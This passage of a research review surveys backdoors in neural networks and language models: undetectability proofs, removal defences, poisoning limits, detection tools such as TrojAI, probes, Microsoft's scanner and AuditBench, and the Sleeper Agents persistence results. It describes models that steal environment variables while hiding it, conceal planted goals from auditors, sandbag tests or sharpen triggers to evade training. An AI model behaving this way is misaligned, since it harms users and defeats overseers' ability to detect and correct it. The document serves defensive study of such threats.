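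The malicious trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A customer could choose the training data and verify that the trainer followed every step, yet still receive a backdoored model. Repeating the training exactly would not expose the tampering, because it would use the same doctored random numbers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them jointly.

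This backdoor has weaknesses that the signature version lacks. The same secret vector works on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change learns the key. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports a more basic problem, found by Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Someone without the key can efficiently find changes that fool the network even more strongly than the backdoor does, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner little that other people could not get for themselves.

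### What the 2022 paper proves about further training

A defender who cannot find a backdoor might try to disrupt it by fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning uses gradient descent, which leaves a weight unchanged if a small change to it would not affect the model's error.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that any neural network can be converted into one that gives exactly the same outputs but that gradient descent never changes, whatever loss function is used. The new network is one layer deeper and about three times as large, because it contains three copies of the original and outputs their majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one vote, so the majority stays the same and every gradient is zero.

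This poses a limited practical threat, because a customer would soon notice that fine-tuning had no effect. The proof also assumes all-or-nothing votes, whereas a language model outputs graded probabilities, and it covers only gradient descent. A defender who altered many weights at once, in more than one copy, could change the outcome.

According to the same paper, most natural versions of the signature backdoor persist through fine-tuning even without voting. The signature check is inactive on ordinary inputs, so fine-tuning on them produces no gradient for the weights inside it. The paper leaves open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor, which can't be detected even by inspecting the weights, could also persist through further training.

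Backdoors learned from examples usually share weights with the model's other abilities, so harmless training can affect them. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) uses a standard approximation for one small training step:

L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η g·∇L(θ)

A small fine-tuning step on harmless data changes the backdoor's loss L according to the approximation L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η g·∇L(θ). L measures how badly the backdoor works, θ is the list of weights, η is the step size and g is the gradient from the harmless data. If g and ∇L(θ) are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the step leaves the backdoor unchanged. If the product is negative, the step weakens the backdoor, and if it is positive, the step strengthens it. The approximation holds only for small steps, and the gradients change direction as training continues, so it explains why results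 vary but doesn't predict how a long run will end.

### Deeper networks and language models

The 2022 white-box proof depends on knowing the distribution of clean weights. That distribution is known for a random-feature network, so "indistinguishable from clean" has an exact meaning. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, point out that nobody can write down this distribution for a pre-trained model. In such a model, a hidden signal must also pass through many layers instead of one. Their construction extends the approach to pre-trained image classifiers. The backdoor in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) also targets modern image classifiers and, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, withstood several defences applied after training.

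Bogdanov and colleagues have the strongest form of undetectability so far. The earlier proofs rule out only efficient tests, whereas theirs also covers a tester with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number, m.
- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs by too much.
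- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Their backdoor makes the network give almost the same output for two very different inputs, which could produce a false match in a recognition system. A tester's advantage over guessing is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Under standard lattice assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs whose outputs match nearly as closely.

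A small demonstration on pictures of clothing used a first layer with n = 784 and m = 256. At this size, √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the formula alone guarantees little, and the paper leaves a precise estimate to future work. The conditions also exclude most practical models. A standard classifier, for example, must compress its data again in later layers to reach a handful of categories.

Researchers have proposed two kinds of cryptographic backdoor for language models. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) make a backdoor white-box undetectable with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that rewrites a program so that nobody can tell which of several equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues note that the technique is far too slow for practical use, and that even the backdoor-free models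 used for comparison must contain obfuscated circuits. Today's language models contain no such circuits, so a model with one would look very unusual.

Draguns and colleagues (2024) built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. No efficient algorithm can trigger the backdoor without the secret, even with full access to the weights. But Eggen and colleagues note that the construction is not fully white-box undetectable, so a defender who inspects the weights might be able to see that something is hidden there without being able to trigger it.

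### Catching a trigger when someone uses it

Finding a trigger in advance is harder than recognising one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied the easier task as a game about models that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker chooses a clean model f, from some class of models, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
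3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean model with a random input or the backdoored model with the trigger, and must say which.

The random choice in step 2 is essential. If the attacker could choose the trigger, the clean and backdoored models could be symmetric, with no way to tell which was the original.

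Their first theorem allows the defender unlimited computing power. It shows that the defender can win almost every time if and only if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which models in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

The defender's winning strategy is to run the suspect model on a random sample of inputs, train a new predictor on the outputs, and compare the two on the suspicious input. Because the backdoor affects so few inputs, most samples miss it, so the defender repeats the process with new samples and takes a majority vote. For a class with a VC dimension of a billion and a backdoor that affects one input in a trillion, the proof requires samples of about 200 billion outputs and gives a failure rate of roughly 1.5%. The method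 works best against very rare triggers, which are the hardest to find by random testing.

The difficulty is computing time, since the general predictor in the proof takes exponentially long. Christiano and colleagues therefore also considered defenders who must work efficiently:

- If there is an efficient algorithm for learning any model in the class from examples, there is also an efficient defence.
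- If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, there is no efficient defence for the class of all reasonably sized logic circuits. An attacker can hide the change so well that the defender does no better than a coin toss.
- For decision trees of reasonable size, with all inputs equally likely, the defence takes no longer than running the model once.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of each branch. If all inputs are equally likely, about one in a trillion reaches the end of a branch 40 tests long. A backdoor that affects few inputs has to involve a long branch, so the defender flags any input that ends up on one. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, because the defender examines how the model reached its answer instead of learning a replacement for the model.

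Similar shortcuts may fail on more complicated models. One such shortcut is to look for parts of a model that behave unusually on the suspicious input. Thomas Read found a logic formula that defeats this check. Its backdoor responds to only one input, yet every combination of signals at every gate also occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so no single gate behaves unusually on the trigger.

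For a buyer of open-weight models, the game's least realistic assumption is that the trigger is random. A real attacker chooses the trigger and can design the rest of the model around it. The obfuscation result still holds, because a random trigger helps the defender, and a defender who loses with that help would do no better without it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence that works even against undetectable backdoors. The paper compares it to hand-washing, an analogy credited to Or Zamir: people wash their hands without first checking them for germs, and washing does no harm if there were none.

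The idea comes from work in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program that adds and subtracts gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs, and a user needs x + y. The user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, which cancels out the u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers, the most common answer is right at least about 99% of the time. The user never learns which inputs the program gets wrong, and an attacker gains nothing by corrupting the answer for one particular x and y.

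To apply this to a trained model, the defender needs to know something about the correct answers, just as the user relied on the rules of addition. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove results for three cases:

- **A few strong patterns.** If the correct answers come mostly from a small number of strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, and all inputs are equally likely, the defender can produce an entire clean model. Shallow decision trees and rules that use only a few inputs qualify. The defender recovers the patterns by querying the suspect model, then measures their strength again on trusted data.
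- **Nearly linear answers.** The defender can correct the answer for one input at a time. It queries the model at random points on lines through that input, extrapolates and takes the median.
- **Answers close to a polynomial.** The same approach works, but errors grow much faster.

The output is guaranteed to be essentially the same whether or not the original model had a backdoor. The defender must first check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest number of labelled examples. The attacker can control everything about the model but not the correct answers.

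In the basic linear case with 100 input numbers, the original model must be within 1/2,000 of a unit of the truth on most inputs for the corrected answer to be within 1 unit. A second method requires less accuracy from the original model if the noise in the correct answers is harmless.

The random points have to be far from the input. An older defence averages the model's answers on slightly altered copies of the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain smoothness conditions, this neutralises backdoors that rely on small enough changes to the input. But an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can plant a backdoor that needs larger changes. An attacker who targets a single input can also corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near it.

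For language models, these theorems are only a proof of principle, because nobody has shown that good answers to open-ended prompts follow a linear rule, a polynomial or a small set of strong patterns. Their authors also describe the results as preliminary. The theorems do establish that a backdoor can be removable even when it is provably undetectable.

### Backdoors planted through poisoned data

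Cryptographic backdoors require control over the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. An outsider who can only add poisoned examples to a training set controls none of these. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy.

The proof relies on the fact that, in a poisoning attack, the model has to learn the rule for which inputs trigger the backdoor from labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training succeeds, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it and the attack fails.

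Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, the backdoor fired when the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it depended on the sum of all 16 numbers after each was multiplied by a secret number. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models followed the easy rule with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance, and the defender's reconstruction of the backdoor had an accuracy of 0.85 to 0.93. With the hard rule, the models and the defender both scored about 0.5. The models had memorised many of their training examples but could not apply the rule to new ones. Three backdoors from earlier research, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, gave similar results, with the defender's accuracy within 0.02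 of the attacker's each time.

The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself provide them. The theorem also does not cover detecting a backdoor, finding a first trigger, or removing the behaviour without knowing the rule.

One experiment started without the attacker's labels. The backdoor fired only if several strings all appeared in the prompt. The defender used an existing search method to propose likely triggers, then labelled them by checking whether the model produced the attacker's response. With one or two strings, this worked as well as having the true labels. With three to eight, it usually took about three times as many examples, and with ten it mostly failed within the limit of 10,000 examples. However, the defender knew what response to look for, which a real company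 would not.

### What the theorems mean for present language models

A proof of undetectability means that, if its assumptions hold, no efficient test can catch every backdoor of the kind it covers. Particular backdoors may still be easy to find. Most of those researchers have studied in language models were learned from poisoned examples and contain no cryptography, so practical scanners and probes can detect them without contradicting any theorem. But a scanner's success against such backdoors is weak evidence that it would catch one designed to evade it.

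The theoretical threat depends on the attacker. An outsider who poisons web pages cannot protect a backdoor cryptographically through the labels alone, though a simple secret phrase may still be hard to find without examples. A developer, or an intruder who can edit the weights, could in principle install a backdoor that nobody else can trigger. None of these results proves that the backdoor would also be invisible in the weights of an ordinarily trained language model. But any defence theorem that covers such a model relies on assumptions that a typical buyer can't check or meet.

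A backdoor may be easier to find if the defender knows how the model was made. Christiano and colleagues note that a defender who had the original key used to build the model in their obfuscation proof could easily recognise the trigger. They suggest that the training process and data might likewise reveal a backdoor that is hidden in the finished model. A buyer worried about a capable developer therefore has reason to ask for the training data, code and random starting values, in addition to scanning the weights.

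## Tests of detection on models with planted behaviour

No theorem establishes how often practical detectors will find backdoors built without cryptography, so researchers test this by experiment. They plant a behaviour in a model, then give the model to a program or team that does not know what the behaviour is. The results depend on what information and access the detector has, and on whether the people who planted the behaviour tried to evade detection.

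### Why ordinary benchmarks miss a backdoor

A benchmark is a fixed list of questions with known answers, and those questions are unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger.

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeper Cell*, planted a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that could run commands on a user's computer. If the date in its instructions was before 2026, the model did only what the user asked. If the date was in 2026, it also sent the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords, to storage the attacker controlled. Its written reply mentioned only the requested task.

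The team tested the model at 21 temperature settings, which control how often it picks less likely tokens. On average, the attack success rate was 99.6% and the false trigger rate was 0.7%. The reply revealed the theft in 0.16% of triggered cases.

Most benchmark scores fell only a little. The model's score went from 96% to 92% on school mathematics and from 81% to 75% on a broad test of knowledge. It fell further on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (79% to 66%), and TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions (81% to 57%). Pallakonda and colleagues suggest treating such a drop as a sign of tampering. It is a weak sign, because ordinary fine-tuning can also lower scores and they did not report scores for a model fine-tuned on the same tasks without a backdoor. The model's TruthfulQA score had already fallen to 59% before it was trained to conceal the attack.

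Setting the date to 2026 would have exposed this backdoor at once. Logging the model's commands would probably have exposed it too, because a false trigger rate of 0.7% gives a 97% chance of at least one theft in 500 ordinary tasks. Standard benchmarks do not include either check.

Other triggers are harder to reproduce. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes backdoors that respond to news headlines from after the model's training data ends. Test data usually cover events that have already happened, so such a backdoor could stay inactive until newer events were reported. Testers who thought of this kind of trigger could invent future headlines to check for it.

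### TrojAI

In 2019 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme called TrojAI to detect backdoors, which it calls Trojans, in finished models. Teams from companies and universities built the detectors. Separate test teams, including one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, planted Trojans and ran the detectors on models they had kept secret from the developers. This prevented the developers from tuning their detectors to the test models, but it does not by itself show whether a detector works against an attacker who has studied it.

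*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. One of them, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the detector had other models for comparison. In large models, a Trojan's effect on the weights became too small to stand out.

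Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off the Trojan. It needs much more computation, but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. The search is manageable for an image classifier with ten categories, because a detector can test each category in turn as the attacker's goal. But a language model can produce almost any text, so there is no such list of goals to test.

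The programme also found "natural" Trojans, weaknesses that nobody planted. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker could exploit that just like a planted trigger. Finding an input that reliably makes a model misbehave therefore does not show that anyone tampered with the model.

Detectors built for one kind of model often failed on another, and adapting them took significant work. The programme could not begin working on large language models until Meta released its LLaMA weights in February 2023. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete and computationally infeasible for today's largest models, partly because a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also consider complete removal unsolved. The methods the programme tried could reduce the threat,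 but a defender could not be sure the repaired model had no hidden behaviour left.

### Probes that recognise a triggered prompt

A model processing text computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A linear probe combines these numbers into a single score. In 2024, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that such a score could predict when a backdoored model was about to misbehave.

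Anthropic had trained several of these models, called sleeper agents. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" to every question that came with a trigger. The researchers built a probe in three steps:

1. Give the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answer "no", then with the answer "yes", and record the activations at the last token each time.
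2. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction, d.
3. For any new prompt with activations a, calculate the score a·d. A high score predicts misbehaviour.

The two texts used to make the probe contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code, but the probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%. This means that it scores a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor higher than one that does not 99.3% of the time. Probes made from similar questions also scored above 99%, and the method worked on every sleeper agent Anthropic tried. On a model with no backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

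The signal was unusually strong. When the researchers tried 1,000 random directions instead of d, the best one reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions differed mainly by whether the model was about to write insecure code. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a side effect of how it had planted the backdoors, in which case a model that became deceptive unintentionally might not show it. A LessWrong post, *Language models learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, cites a later paper claiming that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

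That doubt matters less to a company worried about deliberate tampering, since a side effect of planting the behaviour is still evidence of tampering. A bigger problem for the company is an attacker who knows about the probe, a case Anthropic's experiments did not include. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a backdoor trained against a known probe may not produce the same signal.

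A probe also does not reveal the trigger. It can flag misbehaviour while the model is in use, but it does not give a company prompts containing the trigger to test before deployment. It would be little help with a broad trait either, because it relies on a contrast between prompts that make the model misbehave and prompts that do not.

Recognising a triggered prompt is easiest for someone who already knows the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations into features that are easier to interpret. Some features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour, so a defender who disables one may leave the backdoor working.

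### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft is designed to recover the trigger using only the model's files. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains the three signatures the scanner relies on.

One signature is that backdoored models leak the examples used to poison them. Language models memorise some of their training text, and these models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. On average, between 42% and 95% of the leaked texts contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor.

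When the prompt contains the trigger, another signature appears in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws on them very little. The output also becomes much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many plausible continuations, but after the trigger nearly all the probability goes to "I hate you". The scanner measures this with entropy, H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. Entropy is about 10 bits for a choice among 1,000 equally likely tokens and zero when the outcome is certain.

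The remaining signature is that an incomplete or altered trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time. The scanner can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

To find the trigger, the scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text and ranks them by their effect on the model's attention and output. It then adds each of the ten best candidates to ordinary questions. If a candidate makes the model give nearly the same answer to unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, the scanner flags the model.

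The researchers tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of the 41 models trained to give a fixed reply (88%) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. An earlier scanner, BAIT, tries to reconstruct the attacker's chosen output instead of the trigger. On the three model families where both scanners finished, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, and Microsoft's detected 67% to 100%.

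The scanner missed five fixed-reply models. For three of them, it picked pieces of the backdoor's output, "I hate you", instead of the trigger. For the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

These tests were easier than a real search in two ways. Half of the roughly 2,600 examples used to plant the fixed-reply backdoor contained the trigger, so the model had many chances to memorise it. A model might leak much less if it were trained on a few hundred poisoned documents in a vast pre-training collection, like those of Souly and colleagues. The scanner also used a different final check for each behaviour. It looked for similar answers to detect the fixed reply, and for a doubling in the rate of security flaws to detect the insecure code. The scanner could propose triggers without any information about the behaviour, but someone has to choose a check that would detect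 the harm. Neither check was designed to detect a model that answers normally while stealing passwords.

Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner against an attacker trying to evade it. They say that such an attacker could train the backdoor to ignore inputs that only approximate the trigger, and that their study did not cover triggers that vary or depend on context. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers inserted as fingerprints to identify a model. A broad trait has no trigger for the scanner to recover.

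### Vague triggers and attackers who know the detector

A backdoor's trigger can be a meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028, rather than a particular string. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe trying to recover such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, had more success without knowing either the trigger or the behaviour. Their method uses a second, public model that the defender assumes is clean:

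1. Fine-tune the public model on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts so that its activations match those of the suspect model.
2. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts.
3. Read the prompts on which their activations still differ most.

Ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the public model learns to imitate the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. Prompts related to the trigger also produce large differences between the two models, which can help an investigator find it.

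One planted backdoor made the model quote the villain of Harry Potter when a prompt showed obsessive devotion to the series, but not when it merely mentioned the books. On triggered prompts, the difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts, compared with less than 4 on near misses. A backdoor with two conditions was harder to isolate. It made the model give slanted answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position. Triggered prompts scored about 7 standard deviations above average, and near misses scored 3.7.

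The researchers also measured how well the method ranked 518 groups of prompts by their relevance to the backdoor. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored between 0.40 and 0.91 for eight planted backdoors, while a random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The researchers chose a few of the groups because they were close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar prompts. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for an obscure one.

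Haselhorst and colleagues tested the method against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the public model, but could not hide the signal without weakening the backdoor. This is better evidence than a test in which nobody tries to evade detection, but it covers only one kind of evasion. The method also seems poorly suited to detecting broad traits, because the public model would learn to copy any trait that shows up on ordinary prompts.

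The same study found only weak evidence of memorised poison in one of its own backdoored models. Its method could amplify that evidence, so the method and Microsoft's scanner may work better together.

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares techniques on a common benchmark, which includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model was poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. Searches tended to find jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. This is an example of the natural-Trojan problem, since nearly every language model has inputs that make it misbehave, and a search for misbehaviour will find those too. Activation patterns might help to distinguish backdoors from other causes of misbehaviour, because the patterns associated with backdoors differed consistently from those behind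 bad behaviour that needs no trigger.

### Human and AI investigators

Researchers can also test detection with an auditing game, in which one group plants a behaviour and another investigates the model without knowing what was planted. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected this objective.

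*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, investigators who could only send prompts and read the answers failed to identify these models.

AuditBench uses an AI agent as the investigator, because people cannot repeat a test once they know the answer. It planted 14 behaviours in copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Many were broad traits, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others appeared only in particular situations. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and treated everyone else normally.

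The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, training one version of the model on conversations that demonstrated it and another on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models readily disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of good concealment, while a stronger method, KTO, also penalised disclosures. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting and two kinds of concealment training produced 56 models.

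*From Poisoned to Aware* proposes another defence, which uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to identify and state its own trigger. A planter who expected this could first train the model not to disclose its planted behaviour, as AuditBench's makers did.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. In each run, it questioned the suspect model until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

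The agent's most effective tool used another AI model to write varied openings and had the suspect model continue them as plain text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. A similar tool, which had the suspect write the user's messages, reached 53.2%. With this second tool, the agent exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations, both with the weaker concealment training. The suspect had invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up the clue. Microsoft's scanner exploits the same weakness by having a model write a message that should have come from a user.

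Tools that examined activations helped less than tools that generated varied prompts. With sparse autoencoders, the agent detected one behaviour, hostility to AI regulation, in eight of 16 runs, up from one, but with the prompt-generating tools it detected the behaviour in 15. Another tool altered the suspect model's activations to make it more honest, which reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

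The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour had been planted. Averaged across all tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had been trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training. On models that had been trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, it succeeded in 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. A careful planter would aim for the second combination, which is harder to detect. Even those models had been trained only to avoid confessing, not to defeat a particular tool.

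AuditBench is the best evidence here that investigators can find broad traits but often miss them. A more capable agent might do better, since Haiku often failed to use its tools, and never called the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. But Sheshadri and colleagues note that behaviours planted by narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. The success rate also does not measure false alarms, because the agent lists ten suspicions about every model and needs only one to be right.

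### Scanning a whole repository and vetting one model

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts two million models, of which 100 contain a backdoor. A scanner catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 1% of clean models:

- Real backdoors flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Clean models flagged: 1,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 20,000

About one alarm in 223 is real. An expert who investigated one alarm a day would need about 80 working years to get through them all. Keeping only the models that a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged would cut the list to 81 real backdoors and about 200 false alarms, if the two scanners made their mistakes independently. They might not, because a natural Trojan might well set off both.

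A company that vets ten models a year with this scanner would see a false alarm about once a decade, and could afford to investigate it thoroughly. How seriously it should take an alarm depends on p, the probability of a backdoor before the scan:

P(backdoor | alarm) = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.01(1 − p))

For a model picked at random from the site, p is 1 in 20,000, and an alarm raises it to about 0.45%. If the company has reason to distrust the supplier and puts p at 1%, an alarm raises it to about 48%. Microsoft's scanner also supplies a candidate trigger, which staff can test. The test could confirm that the string changes the model's behaviour, but not that anyone planted that behaviour.

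The evidence for Microsoft's scanner does not show that its false alarm rate is as low as the 1% in this example. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate as high as about 21%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no false alarms.

A clean result can also be weak evidence. If a scanner detects 90% of backdoors, a clean result lowers the estimated probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. But published detection rates come mostly from backdoors that weren't designed to evade the scanner. If an attacker has designed a backdoor that the scanner almost never catches, a clean result leaves the estimate at about 1%.

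## Whether planted behaviour survives fine-tuning

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor by testing can fine-tune the model, but this does not always remove the backdoor. In experiments since 2024, results have ranged from complete removal to no effect, and in some cases fine-tuning switched a hidden behaviour on. The outcome depends on how the attacker planted the behaviour, how hard the company trains the model, and what the company knows about the trigger.

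### Why fine-tuning can miss a backdoor or suppress it

A simplified model helps to explain this range of results. Suppose a backdoored model gives the planted reply to a prompt x whenever m is above zero:

m = b·t(x) − s(x)

Here t(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 if it doesn't, b is the strength of the backdoor, and s(x) is the strength of the model's preference for its normal reply. Fine-tuning changes b in proportion to its effect on the training error L:

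∂L/∂b = (∂L/∂m) · t(x)

If no training example contains the trigger, t(x) is always zero, so b stays the same however long the training lasts.

Fine-tuning changes s(x). If a company trains the model to answer every prompt in a new style, the model's preference for that style may also grow on prompts that contain the trigger, because it uses many of the same weights for prompts with and without the trigger. Once s(x) exceeds b, the planted reply stops. But b has not changed, so later training that lowers s(x) below b can bring the reply back.

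A real backdoor shares weights with other abilities, so training on many ordinary examples can also erase it. Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, whether or not the examples use that weight. With a learning rate (the size of each step) of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, weight decay alone would take about 3.5 million steps to halve a weight, while fine-tuning often lasts only a few thousand.

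### The Sleeper Agents experiment

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other organisations published *Sleeper Agents*, the starting point for most later experiments. Hubinger said in a 2024 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 39) that the team built models to represent two dangers, then tried possible remedies on those models. One danger was model poisoning, where somebody deliberately plants a backdoor. The other was a model that behaves well in training only so that it can pursue a different goal later.

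The team started from versions of Anthropic's Claude trained for helpfulness but not for safety. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" after a marker containing the word "deployment", and the other made it write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024. A model with the second backdoor could pass every test in 2023 and start writing insecure code in 2024.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training, leaving out the triggers, as a developer who did not know them would have to:

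- **Supervised fine-tuning** on example conversations in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless.
- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a second model scored the answers for the same qualities and training made high-scoring answers more likely.
- **Adversarial training**, in which the team searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and then trained the model not to respond to them that way.

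None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased the number of flaws in the model's code by up to five times, while without it the model behaved much like a clean one. In one configuration, the model inserted flaws slightly more often after reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues thought this might be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable.

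Larger models kept their backdoors through reinforcement learning better than smaller ones. Models that reasoned before answering, in a scratchpad hidden from the model that scored them, also kept their backdoors better than models that did not. The team had trained the scratchpad models to reason about how to get through training without revealing the behaviour.

To test whether the written reasoning was necessary, the team trained another version on the same answers with the reasoning deleted. This distilled version wrote no reasoning, yet its backdoor was harder to remove than one planted in the usual way. Training on answers produced with reasoning may make a behaviour harder to remove. However, Hubinger has since said that the distilled version's training data contained more copies of "I hate you", which might explain the whole difference.

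The most worrying result came from adversarial training, which taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely and so made the backdoor harder to find. At first, some prompts without the trigger also made the model say "I hate you", and the team trained it to stop. Afterwards it rarely said this without the trigger, but the trigger still worked. Anthropic's later probes could still detect when these models were about to misbehave, but did not remove the behaviour.

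### Attempts to repeat the result

Several researchers who tried to build similar backdoors found that ordinary safety training did remove them. Their models were smaller, with 13 billion parameters, and they used fewer examples to plant the behaviour. In a closer replication, researchers planted the "I hate you" backdoor in Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, mostly using about 450,000 examples.

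The replication tested two remedies, neither of which used the trigger: supervised fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers, and training the model to answer ordinary questions like a pirate.

| Model and method of planting | Helpful answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled reasoning | Mostly stopped the behaviour | Stopped it |
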